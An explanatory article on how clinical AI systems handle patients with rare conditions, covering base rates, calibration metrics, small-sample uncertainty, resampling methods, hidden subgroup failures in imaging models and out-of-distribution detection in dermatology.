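# Explaining clinical AI decisions about patients with rare conditions

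## Rare conditions and the AI systems that assess them

In Europe, a condition is defined as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) systems take in information about a patient, such as symptoms, laboratory values, images or gene variants, and return a diagnosis, a list of candidate diagnoses or an estimate of risk. Most learn from the records of past patients, and their output is better supported when many of those patients resembled the current one. When the current patient has a rare condition, the records contain few similar patients and sometimes none. A clinician may want to know why the system produced its output and whether it can be trusted for such patients.

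### Definition and scale

Legal thresholds for rarity vary. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) compares the European limit with those of Japan (fewer than 1 in 2,500 people) and the United States (no more than 200,000 people in the country). The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted a resolution on rare diseases in 2025, and WHO's *Global action plan on rare diseases* (2026) sets out the timetable for a ten-year plan due in 2028. The resolution's draft text, the WHO Executive Board's *Rare Diseases* (2025), contains the figures that papers in the field commonly repeat: over 7,000 known conditions, more than 300 million people, and a diagnosis that can take over five years. In the same draft, member states asked WHO to look for opportunities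 to use digital tools, including AI, in diagnosis and treatment.

Counts of rare diseases are approximate. Orphanet, a catalogue that the French medical research institute Inserm maintains, held 6,527 rare disorders in July 2025. The National Organization for Rare Disorders in the United States lists more than 10,000, according to *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition*, but the organization's experts have written full reports on only 1,320 of them. The totals probably differ partly because the two organizations draw the lines between diseases differently, since Orphanet's figure leaves out 1,084 subtypes and the American list merges several older entries.

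The estimate of 300 million people comes from *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (2019), by Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues. They added up the recorded prevalence of 3,585 conditions and got 3.5–5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people. Their sum omits rare cancers, infections and poisonings, and they had usable data for only about two-thirds of the remaining conditions, so the true number is probably higher.

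In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,507 people in Europe who had a confirmed rare disease or a relative with one. Diagnosis took an average of 4.7 years from the first symptoms, but half the patients were diagnosed within about nine months, while a quarter waited five years or more. Some 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, which included doctors dismissing the symptoms or attributing them to psychological causes. The analysis excluded people still searching for a diagnosis, which probably makes the waits look shorter than they are.

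Patients are spread unevenly across rare conditions, and this is the most important fact for a system that learns from cases. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that 84.5% of the conditions they analysed affect fewer than one person in a million, while 390 conditions account for more than 98% of patients. Statisticians call the many conditions that each supply very few cases a long tail. In a hospital network with records on two million people, a condition at the 1 in 2,000 threshold would supply about 1,000 patients, and a condition at one in a million would supply two.

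Patients with a rare condition may be hard to find in hospital records. Hospitals in much of the world record diagnoses with ICD-10, the tenth edition of WHO's International Classification of Diseases, but Lucano and colleagues found an exact ICD-10 equivalent for only 415 of Orphanet's 6,527 disorders (6.4%). The rest share a code with broader or neighbouring diagnoses, so a developer who searches records by code will often retrieve a mixture of patients and have no simple way to tell which of them had the rare condition.

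### Three situations

Rarity causes different problems depending on what the system has to decide and what its developers had to train it on.

Sometimes the training data includes only a few cases of the condition. One example is Brugada syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder that can cause sudden death. Doctors diagnose it from the electrocardiogram (ECG), and several groups want to automate the task. *AI-ECG classification for Brugada syndrome* describes the main danger as overfitting. A model trained on few labelled recordings can fit the peculiarities of those patients and then miss others whose recordings look different. Developers can reduce the danger by training first on a large general collection of ECGs and then adjusting the model on the Brugada cases, though this adds no new Brugada patients.

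In other cases the condition is absent from the training data. A model with a fixed list of labels must then either return a wrong label or abstain, which means declining to answer and handing the case to a person. DeepGestalt, a system that looks for genetic conditions in photographs of faces, covers more than 200 of them, according to *The expanding role of artificial intelligence in personalised medicine*. For a child with any other condition, every label on its list is wrong. Longer lists help only for a time, because Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, has added an average of 123 disorders a year since 2020.

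In the remaining situation, the rare condition is already in the patient's notes, and a general model assesses the patient for something else. For example, a woman with Fabry disease, an inherited enzyme deficiency that gradually damages the kidneys, heart and nerves, comes to hospital with a fever. The hospital's software scores her risk of sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. The model's developers had thousands of sepsis cases to learn from, but they probably lacked a comparable case, a past patient who resembled her in the ways that matter for this decision. A kidney measurement that would signal fresh damage in most patients may be normal for her.

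Hospitals widely use general clinical models. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, was running in 731 American hospitals in August 2025, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Work on AI for rare conditions mostly concerns diagnosis, but general models like this one may assess patients for the rest of their lives after they are diagnosed.

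### Families of system

To build a classifier, developers collect records or images that someone has already labelled with the answer, and adjust the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The result may be a short formula or a deep neural network with millions of adjustable values. DeepGestalt and the Epic Sepsis Model are both classifiers, and the Epic model adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. The long tail of rare conditions affects classifiers most directly because they usually have no information about a condition beyond the cases in their training data.

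Matching tools start from knowledge that people have already recorded. *Applying artificial intelligence to rare diseases* (Germain, Gruson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual two steps. Software first extracts the patient's signs and symptoms from the medical record and converts them into phenotype terms, which are standard codes, usually from a vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology. It then calculates how closely these terms match the recorded features of each disease, or those of patients who already have a diagnosis. Some tools, such as Exomiser, also use the patient's gene variants.

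A tool that compares patients with disease descriptions can suggest a condition without using any past cases, as long as someone has described the condition. Developers can also train a model on such descriptions. *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases* presents SHEPHERD, a system that the Zitnik Lab at Harvard trained entirely on simulated patients. The lab then tested it on 465 real patients, who had 299 different diseases between them. Of those diseases, 83% appeared in only one patient, which would have given an ordinary classifier little to learn from.

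Language models are the newest family. They learn from very large collections of text and reply in text, so a clinician can give them ordinary notes and ask for possible diagnoses. They need no labelled cases of a condition and have no fixed list of answers. Some rely on what they learned in training, while others also search for papers, guidelines and case reports before answering. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRare, which searches in this way and connects a language model to more than 40 tools. Some of these tools analyse phenotype terms and gene variants, so this family overlaps with the matching tools.

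Search lets a system use descriptions published after its training ended, but for many rare conditions there is little literature to find. *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap* (Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,257 rare diseases other than cancers. Half of them had publications but no registered clinical trial, and the median disease in that half had 54 publications. Matching tools depend on the same literature, because curators compile their databases from it. Language models add another difficulty, since they can write as fluently about a disease with five papers as about one with five thousand.

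### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination and calibration are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well a system's scores separate patients who have a condition from those who do not. Calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the system is well calibrated, 80% of the patients it gives an 80% risk will turn out to have the condition.

Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have sepsis. One model gives those ten a risk of 90% and everyone else a risk of 40%. It discriminates perfectly, because every patient with sepsis scores above every patient without it, but it is poorly calibrated, because none of the 90 patients given a risk of 40% has sepsis. A second model gives all 100 patients a risk of 10%, which exactly matches the rate of sepsis in the group but does not help clinicians decide whom to treat.

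Researchers usually report discrimination as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. When Wong and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model in four American health systems, the AUROC was a respectable 0.82 to 0.92. But the same score meant different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the hospital in Michigan would have needed an alarm threshold of 14 out of 100, and the Emory hospitals in Georgia a threshold of 37. A patient with a score of 25 would have set off the alarm in Michigan but not at Emory. Each site had tuned the model to its own past patients, and the base rate of sepsis (how common it was among all patients) also differed, from 2.2% to 7.1%. The gap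 in thresholds is a good reason not to read such a score as a percentage, although it doesn't directly measure calibration.

A model that performs well on average can still perform poorly for some groups of patients. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built to predict which hospital patients would deteriorate and tested on about 61,000 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.986 overall, but 0.81 among 562 patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. This means that when the model compared a patient who deteriorated with one who did not, it ranked them in the wrong order about 1 time in 70 overall and about 1 time in 5 within that group. Neither condition is rare, and the researchers built the model for illustration, so the figures do not carry over to rare diseases. Performance in the group improved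 when the researchers added more training data from similar patients, but for a rare condition there may be too few patients to do this.

Averages across all patients can easily hide poor calibration for those with a rare condition. In a hospital with 100,000 patients, 50 might have a particular rare condition. If the model gives each of the 50 a sepsis risk of 10% when the true risk is 60%, the average predicted risk for the whole hospital shifts by only 0.025 percentage points, far too little to notice on a chart of overall calibration.

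### Kinds of explanation

A system's output can be explained in several ways, depending partly on the family of system. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed. For the woman with Fabry disease, it might show that her heart rate and a kidney measurement raised her sepsis score the most. Explanation by similar cases shows the clinician earlier patients whom the system rates as similar to the current one, as the Zitnik Lab does with a function called "patients-like-me". With a rare condition, even the most similar patient on file may be very different.

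Matching tools can list the findings that a patient shares with a disease description. For Fabry disease, these might include burning pain in the hands and feet, reduced sweating and protein in the urine, each of which a clinician can check at the bedside. Language models can give a written rationale with their answers, and DeepRare links the steps of its rationale to published sources. Any of these explanations can be convincing without being faithful, that is, without describing what produced the output.

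Even a faithful explanation covers only one output for one patient. Evidence of how well the system performs on similar patients comes from testing. The attribution for the woman with Fabry disease could accurately describe the role of the kidney measurement, and her doctor still wouldn't know whether the model works in people whose kidneys have been failing for years. Wong and colleagues checked for differences in the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Her doctor could learn something from a similar audit about how well the model performs for women or people of her age, but not for people with her disease.

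Evidence from tests of the diagnostic systems is also often limited. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, reviewed 81 studies of AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children, two-thirds of them published since 2024. Only 21 included external validation, which tests a system on data from a source not used to develop it. Twelve had a prospective component, in which researchers collected data as events unfolded rather than using old records.

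## Statistical theory: what a handful of cases can and cannot support

### One test in three settings

The meaning of a positive test result depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. Take a test with a sensitivity of 90%, so that 90% of people with the condition test positive, and a specificity of 95%, so that 95% of people without it test negative. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the base rate to give the probability that a person with a positive result has the condition:

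probability = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The part before the division sign is the share of people who are true positives. The square brackets contain all the positives, true and false. The table applies the rule to groups of 20,000 people.

| Setting | Base rate | True positives | False positives | Positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
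| Test set, half with the condition | 50% | 9,000 | 500 | 94.7% |
| Specialist clinic | 5% | 900 | 950 | 48.6% |
| General population | 1 in 2,000 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

In all three settings, a positive result is 18 times as likely in someone with the condition as in someone without it (90% against 5%). But in the general population, there are 1,999 people without the condition for each person who has it. If a developer reports only the first row, the figure is correct but would badly mislead a family doctor.

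A probability of 0.9% may still be useful, since it is about 18 times the starting probability of 0.05%. Its usefulness depends on what the doctor would do next. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) explain that a doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Acting on a positive result in the general population means about 111 false alarms for each patient found. That might be acceptable if the next step is a cheap blood test, but not if it is a heart biopsy.

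Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure of this test. In the general population, the test is right about 95% of the time, while labelling everyone healthy would be right 99.95% of the time but miss every patient with the condition.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A classifier's probabilities reflect the base rate in its training data. A model trained on 500 patients with a condition and 500 without it gives probabilities as if half of all people had the condition. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give case-control studies as an example, because researchers in these studies choose how many affected and unaffected people to include.

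The correction is easiest in odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the condition in the new setting ÷ odds of the condition in the training data)

Suppose a model trained on the half-and-half data, where the odds of the condition are 1 to 1, gives a patient a probability of 94.7%, or odds of 18 to 1. In the specialist clinic the odds of the condition are 1 to 19, so the patient's odds become 18 to 19, a probability of 48.6%. In the general population they are 1 to 1,999, and the probability falls to 0.9%. These figures match the table because the correction is Bayes' rule in another form. A patient in the general population would need an uncorrected score of 99.95% to have an even chance of the condition.

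*Shift Happens* (2021) gives a version of the formula for models that choose between many diagnoses. The developer multiplies each diagnosis's probability by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The formula cannot help with a condition that was absent from the training data, because the old base rate is zero and the model has no probability to adjust.

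The correction works well in image analysis. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained neural networks on 30 medical image tasks and tested them on data in which some classes were up to ten times as common as others. Calibration worsened as the class mix moved away from the balanced one used in development. A correction based on the new base rates kept the error close to zero, even when the researchers deliberately made those rates slightly wrong. Temperature scaling, a popular method that makes all of a model's predictions more confident or less confident, was not enough. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibrating the model. The 10 to 1 ratio in these tests is also far below the 1,999 to 1 ratio for a condition that affects 1 person in 2,000. For such a condition, the correction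 is much larger and depends on a base rate that may be little more than a guess. If the true rate is 1 in 4,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the corrected probability is half as high.

The formula also assumes that the condition looks the same in both settings and differs only in frequency. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider this reasonable in many clinical contexts because the disease causes the findings. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* likewise advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, though it acknowledges exceptions.

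*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses a hypothetical test for bacterial infection to show how a test's measured accuracy can depend on which patients are studied. Researchers first try the test on patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and on healthy controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, which implies that a positive result would be right 78% of the time in a general practice where 10% of patients are infected. In a second study, on the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity 92%. With the same 10% infected, a positive result is right only 50% of the time. The results differ because the first study included no borderline patients.

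The example is hypothetical, but Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern in a large sample of diagnostic studies. Estimated sensitivity was higher, and specificity lower, where a condition was more common. Rare conditions are probably more prone to this problem than common ones, because doctors tend to recognise the most pronounced cases first, and those are the cases that reach the registries and journals. A model trained on them may be less sensitive in patients with mild disease, and adjusting the base rate will not correct for that.

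### How little ten cases prove

Suppose a system diagnoses ten patients with a rare condition and gets all ten right. Its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, because a system with that error rate has about a 5% chance of diagnosing all ten correctly (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering this upper limit to 10% would take 29 correct diagnoses in a row, lowering it to 5% would take 59, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300.

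If the system gets eight of the ten right, the observed accuracy is 80%, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 44% to 97%. A system with a true accuracy of 44% would get eight or more right in about one test in 40, and a system with a true accuracy of 97% would get eight or fewer right about as often. The interval narrows slowly as the number of cases grows.

| Correct answers | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
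|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77–82% |

For many rare conditions, there are fewer than ten patients to test a system on. If a hospital has only two and the system gets both right, we learn very little about its accuracy, since a system that is right half the time would get both right in one such test out of four.

Pooling patients with different conditions gives a more precise estimate of a system's average accuracy, but not of its accuracy for each condition. The Zitnik Lab had enough test patients to estimate SHEPHERD's average accuracy to within about five percentage points, but usually only one patient per disease, which was too few to show how accurate it is for any one disease. Alshreef (2026), in *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers*, warns of the same problem in cancer. Combining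 several rare subtypes in one model provides more cases for estimating its overall accuracy, but the overall figure can conceal complete failure on one subtype.

These intervals account only for chance. They assume that the ten patients are a random sample of those the system will be used on and are independent of one another. Ten patients from two families, or from one hospital with one scanner, provide less information than ten independent patients would. The intervals also assume that nobody used the test patients to design the model. Alshreef recommends keeping each patient's data entirely in either the training set or the test set, including when developers choose which features to use, even though the shortage of patients with a rare condition makes it tempting to use everyone for both.

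### How good overall calibration can hide failure

Suppose a diagnostic system gives 10,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 9,000 are right. Its calibration is perfect overall. But if it correctly diagnoses only four of the 20 patients who have a rare condition, its accuracy for those patients is 20%, despite its 90% confidence.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

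ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × (gap between the share correct and the average confidence)

The ECE uses the absolute value of the gap. In the example, all the answers fall in one bin, where the share correct and the average confidence are both 90%, so the ECE is zero.

The formula misses the failure because it groups answers only by confidence, so errors in opposite directions cancel. At 90% confidence, 18 of the 20 patients with the rare condition should have been diagnosed correctly, but only 4 were. Among the other 9,980 patients, there were 14 more correct diagnoses than expected (8,996 instead of 8,982). Separating the two groups would not help much, because the formula weights each group by its size. The gap of 70 percentage points for the rare condition would add 0.14 points to the total, and the gap for everyone else would add another 0.14, giving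 an ECE of 0.28 percentage points, which would still look excellent in a paper.

This kind of cancellation also happens in real models. *Towards Reliable Rare Category Analysis on Graphs via Individual Calibration* (2023) found it in non-medical data, where models were overconfident about rare classes and underconfident about common ones. Temperature scaling made the error for the rare class worse. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for hidden errors in twelve open-weight language models, smaller than today's leading systems, using four question sets, one of which came from medical exams. In 18 of the 48 model and question-set pairs, calibration error in the worst region was at least six percentage points above the overall figure.

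The method finds such regions without knowing in advance where to look, by averaging a model's errors over many similar questions. The 18 worst regions contained 41% of the test questions on average, so this result is evidence that the method can find large regions of error. An isolated patient has few similar cases to average over, so the estimate for that patient is mostly noise.

Another option is to calculate the error separately for each diagnosis and average the results, so that a rare condition counts as much as a common one. This class-wise version can also miss the failure. A model that gives every patient a 0% probability of a condition with a base rate of 1 in 2,000 never identifies anyone who has it, yet its calibration error for that condition is only 0.05 percentage points, the difference between 0% and the base rate. *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko,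 Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022) proves more generally that when a model almost always underestimates a condition's probability, the class-wise error cannot be much larger than the frequency of the condition. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes a stricter measure that takes the largest gap in any bin for any diagnosis. In this example, that measure would also be 0.05 points, since every patient is in the same bin.

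Whether the 90% was a mistake for the 20 patients depends on whether anyone could have picked them out beforehand. If the rare condition was already in their notes, as it was for the woman with Fabry disease, the system had the information and 90% was the wrong figure. If the rare condition was the diagnosis the system had to find, 90% may have been the best estimate anyone could offer from the findings at the time. A system that is right 90% of the time is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 patients, and its mistakes will naturally fall on patients whose illness looks like something more common. A well-calibrated system can therefore miss most patients with a rare condition. To detect this, researchers have to count how many patients with each final diagnosis the system diagnosed correctly, and also check its confidence in groups that a clinician could recognise at the start.

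### Why predictions lean towards common diagnoses

Most training methods adjust a model to reduce its average error over all the training cases, so each condition influences the model roughly in proportion to its number of cases. If five of 10,000 patients have a rare condition, a model that misses all five loses only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, and a small improvement on a common disease easily offsets that loss.

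This tendency to favour common diagnoses is partly justified. Suppose a patient's findings are 18 times as likely with a rare condition as with a common one, but the common condition is 400 times as frequent. The odds are still about 22 to 1 in favour of the common condition. The rest of the tendency comes from having too little data. With only five cases of the rare condition, the model may never learn that the findings are 18 times as likely with it, and then it has to rely mostly on how common each diagnosis is.

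A lower threshold for raising an alarm can solve the problem, but only if the model has learned to give patients with the rare condition higher scores than other patients. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated models for an outcome that affected 1% of patients. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the typical model caught none of the affected patients, although its probabilities were well calibrated, because few patients had a risk near 50%. With a threshold of 1%, the models caught many more of the affected patients but also raised more false alarms. Flores and colleagues add that a clinician using a single threshold needs the probabilities to be right only around that threshold. A doctor who refers everyone with a risk above 2% will refer a patient whether the risk is 60% or 80%.

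### Reweighting and oversampling

Many developers try to counter a model's bias toward common conditions by rebalancing the training data. They can weight errors on rare cases more heavily, copy rare cases (oversampling) or discard common ones (undersampling). A popular method, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique (SMOTE), creates artificial patients by choosing points between real patients with the condition and their nearest neighbours.

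Copying or discarding cases until the two groups are equal changes the base rate that the model learns, which should distort its probabilities. If 1% of patients have the outcome, the correction formula implies that balancing the data multiplies the predicted odds by 99. A patient with a true risk of 1% would get a score of 50%, and one with a true risk of 5% would get 84%.

The simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues closely match the formula. The researchers measured how far each model's predictions would have to shift on the log-odds scale to be right on average. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, the formula predicts a shift of −4.6 (the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6). The median shift was −4.5 or lower for models trained on balanced data and close to zero for models trained on the original data. Balancing did not improve discrimination in these simulations, and the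 researchers could get about the same gain in sensitivity by moving the threshold.

The result was the same in real data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. But the models trained on balanced data overestimated risk so much that a doctor who operates at a predicted risk of 30% or more would have done worse by using them than by operating on nobody.

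Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, extended this to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several types of model. On average, balancing lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. It also made the predictions less accurate, raising the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome) by 0.029 to 0.080. The one clear gain in discrimination came from undersampling in a very large intensive care dataset, where the AUROC for predicting low blood sugar rose from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score also rose, from 0.016 to 0.118. The rarest outcome in the study affected 1.9% of cases, nearly 40 times as common as a condition at the 1 in 2,000 threshold. Andersen and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for very small and very unbalanced datasets.

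Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm SMOTE does. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested it on five public datasets and found that it raised the ECE by only 0.9 percentage points on average, while undersampling raised it from 0.8 to 39.5 points on the most unbalanced dataset. Liu considers the harm from SMOTE small and usually worth accepting. That is reasonable for a common outcome, but an increase of 0.9 points is 18 times the base rate of a condition that affects 1 in 2,000 people.

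Researchers also disagree about whether the damage is easy to repair. Liu found that a single recalibration step removed it, and van den Goorbergh and colleagues corrected the average predictions. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a 2025 simulation study in which recalibration did not always work. According to Liu, the simple correction for base rates does not work for SMOTE, because the artificial patients change what the condition looks like in the data as well as how common it is. Recalibration also requires real patients in their natural proportions. To set aside ten patients with a condition that affects 1 in 2,000, a developer would need the records of about 20,000 people, and would then have ten fewer of them to train on.

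The same review found that none of 71 empirical studies of SMOTE reported any measure of calibration. If a model's developers say they "handled class imbalance", clinicians should therefore not treat its scores as probabilities unless the developers also report a calibration check on data with the natural proportions of patients with and without the condition.

None of these methods adds information about the rare condition. A developer who gives five patients 400 times their normal weight also gives that extra weight to anything those five share by chance, such as their age or the hospital that treated them. Undersampling can leave too few patients to fit a model. In one of the simulated scenarios, it left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without for a model with 24 predictors, and the standard fitting method often failed to reach a solution.

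### When knowledge stands in for cases

A system may still be accurate on a condition with few cases, because it can draw on other sources of knowledge. The calculations so far cover only what a system can learn from cases of one condition, or what a test on those cases can prove.

A finding that almost never occurs without a rare condition can be strong evidence for it. Suppose a laboratory test is positive in 90% of people with a rare disease and in only 1 in 100,000 people without it. A positive result is 90,000 times as likely in someone who has the disease as in someone who doesn't. If 1 in 2,000 of the people tested have the disease, a person who tests positive has about a 98% chance of having it. If biochemists already understand why the disease produces the result, a matching tool can use that knowledge in place of training cases.

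Knowledge can also come from related conditions. A model that has learned from thousands of common tumours what an abnormal cell nucleus looks like does not have to learn it again for a rare one. Partial pooling is a formal way to combine such indirect evidence with a few direct cases. Suppose a system has been right 70% of the time on related conditions, and a statistician decides to count this record as 20 cases of the new condition. If the system gets the first two new cases right, the combined estimate of its accuracy is (14 + 2) ÷ (20 + 2), or 73%. This is much more sensible than an estimate of 100% from the two cases alone.

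The method relies on the judgement that the conditions are related. If the new condition is actually very different and the system gets only two of the first ten cases right, the combined estimate is (14 + 2) ÷ (20 + 10), or 53%, whereas the new cases alone give 20%. The fewer the new cases, the more the estimate depends on this judgement and the longer a mistake in it can go unnoticed.

Alshreef is cautious about how far such knowledge transfers. Pooling rare breast cancers could help a model learn shared features and find similar past patients. But the subtypes differ biologically, and Alshreef argues that success on common cancers doesn't prove a model is safe on rare ones. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it doesn't show that transfer fails. The case for shared knowledge is strongest when someone has already described how the rare condition differs from familiar ones,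 and weakest when the condition reverses a familiar pattern, for example when a laboratory value that is reassuring in most patients is a warning sign.

### What only measurement can settle

Statistical theory can show that a score needs correcting, but not whether the condition looks the same in the clinic as it did in the training data. It provides ways to combine evidence from related conditions, but someone has to find out whether they are related in the ways that matter to the system. Two systems with the same training data and overall calibration can also behave differently on the next patient with a rare condition, and no formula can determine which one a hospital should buy.

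No one can fully check a system's confidence in a diagnosis for a single patient. If a system gives a 70% probability of a disease, that figure is consistent with the patient having it or not. *Local Calibration* (2021) cites a proof of a similar limit for systems that predict a quantity and always give the same output for the same input. Researchers can only check confidence over a group, and they must decide who belongs in it. A system could be well calibrated for patients with kidney disease as a whole but badly wrong for those who have Fabry disease. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of one probability, also depends on past cases and on the choice of group.

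Testing a system on one rare condition may still take fewer patients than the wide intervals suggest, if the question is modest. Eighteen patients may be enough to show that a system is right more than half the time. If the test is to get at least 13 of them right, a system with a true accuracy of 50% would pass only about 5% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would pass 87% of the time. Finer distinctions require many more patients. To tell an accuracy of 80% from one of 70% with similar reliability, researchers would need about 120 patients. For a condition that affects one person in a million, that is everyone who has it in a population of 120 million.

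## Tests of image and risk models on patients with uncommon conditions

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy for a group of patients only if someone has recorded who belongs to the group. Labels in medical image collections are often too coarse for this. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for the presence of unlabelled subgroups within a labelled class. A model can do badly on one of these subgroups while its overall score stays high.

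### Hidden subgroups in X-rays

One of their tests used a model that detects hip fractures on pelvic X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model detected 98.1% of them overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures. Because there were so few subtle fractures, the true detection rate for them could be from about 75% to 97%.

A second test used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the model had probably learned to rely partly on the tube. It performed worse on untreated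 patients, whose lives may be in danger.

Neither condition is rare, but most rare diseases, like the subtle fractures, have no diagnostic code of their own. A test that groups patients by code will therefore not show how a model performs on patients with these diseases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automatically find subgroups on which a model performs poorly, by grouping images that the model represents similarly and comparing error rates between groups. This worked for collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method barely separated the known subgroups. It also considered only groups of more than 100 images, far more than could be collected for most rare diseases.

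Later researchers changed the training instead. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes methods that reduce a model's error on its worst-performing group, rather than its average error as in ordinary training. The standard version requires a group label for each training patient. Newer versions need fewer labels, and some achieve this by focusing on the cases that are hard for the model. With only a handful of patients, these methods carry the same risk as any other reweighting.

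Automatic grouping can also miss a subgroup because of how neural networks are trained, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Training tends to make a network discard differences between images that do not help it predict the labels. If the network has discarded the feature that distinguishes a subgroup, grouping images by the network's representation will not find that subgroup.

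### How out-of-distribution detection works

A system could also abstain when a patient is unlike those it was trained on. Out-of-distribution detection scores how different each patient is from the training data, and the system refers any case above a threshold to a clinician.

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested a classifier at Google on photographs of skin conditions. The 14,427 cases came from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. The model had to name 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each. Another 199 conditions had fewer cases, and the researchers split these so that none appeared in both the training and test sets. The test set had 1,192 cases of the common conditions and 937 cases of 65 conditions that were new to the model. Because the researchers grouped conditions by the number of cases in this collection, some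 of the 199 may be too common to count as rare under the European definition.

In the simplest method, the detector checks the highest probability that the classifier gives to any of its 26 labels. If that probability is only 30%, the case is probably unfamiliar. The method can miss unfamiliar cases because neural networks often give one label a high probability for these patients too.

Another method uses distance in the model's internal representation. Just before its final step, the network in this study reduced each patient's photographs to 512 numbers, which can be treated as a position in a 512-dimensional space. Patients with the same condition tend to lie close together. The developer calculates the centre and spread of each known condition, then measures how far a new patient lies from them, allowing for the spread. A patient far from every known condition gets a high unfamiliarity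 score. Describing the spread takes a lot of data because, according to Roy and colleagues, it requires estimating more than 262,000 values. Some of the 26 conditions had only about 80 training cases.

The third approach trains the model on examples of outliers. In its basic form, the developer adds a "none of these" label and trains the model to apply it to uncommon conditions. Roy and colleagues instead gave each of 68 uncommon conditions its own label and added up the 68 probabilities to get the unfamiliarity score. A patient with a new condition may not fit any one label well, but the total can still be high.

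| Method | AUROC | Common cases wrongly flagged when catching 95% of unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Output score | 0.721 | 81% |
| Distance | 0.681 | 90% |
| One extra label for outliers | 0.756 | 72% |
| A label for each outlier condition | 0.794 | 66% |
| Five models combined | 0.830 | 61% |

Even the system with the best result would be hard to use in a clinic. About 20% of the patients in the original collection had one of the uncommon conditions. Among 100 patients with that mix, the combined system would flag 19 of the 20 with an uncommon condition, but it would also flag 49 of the other 80. A dermatologist would have to see 68 of the 100. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the uncommon conditions.

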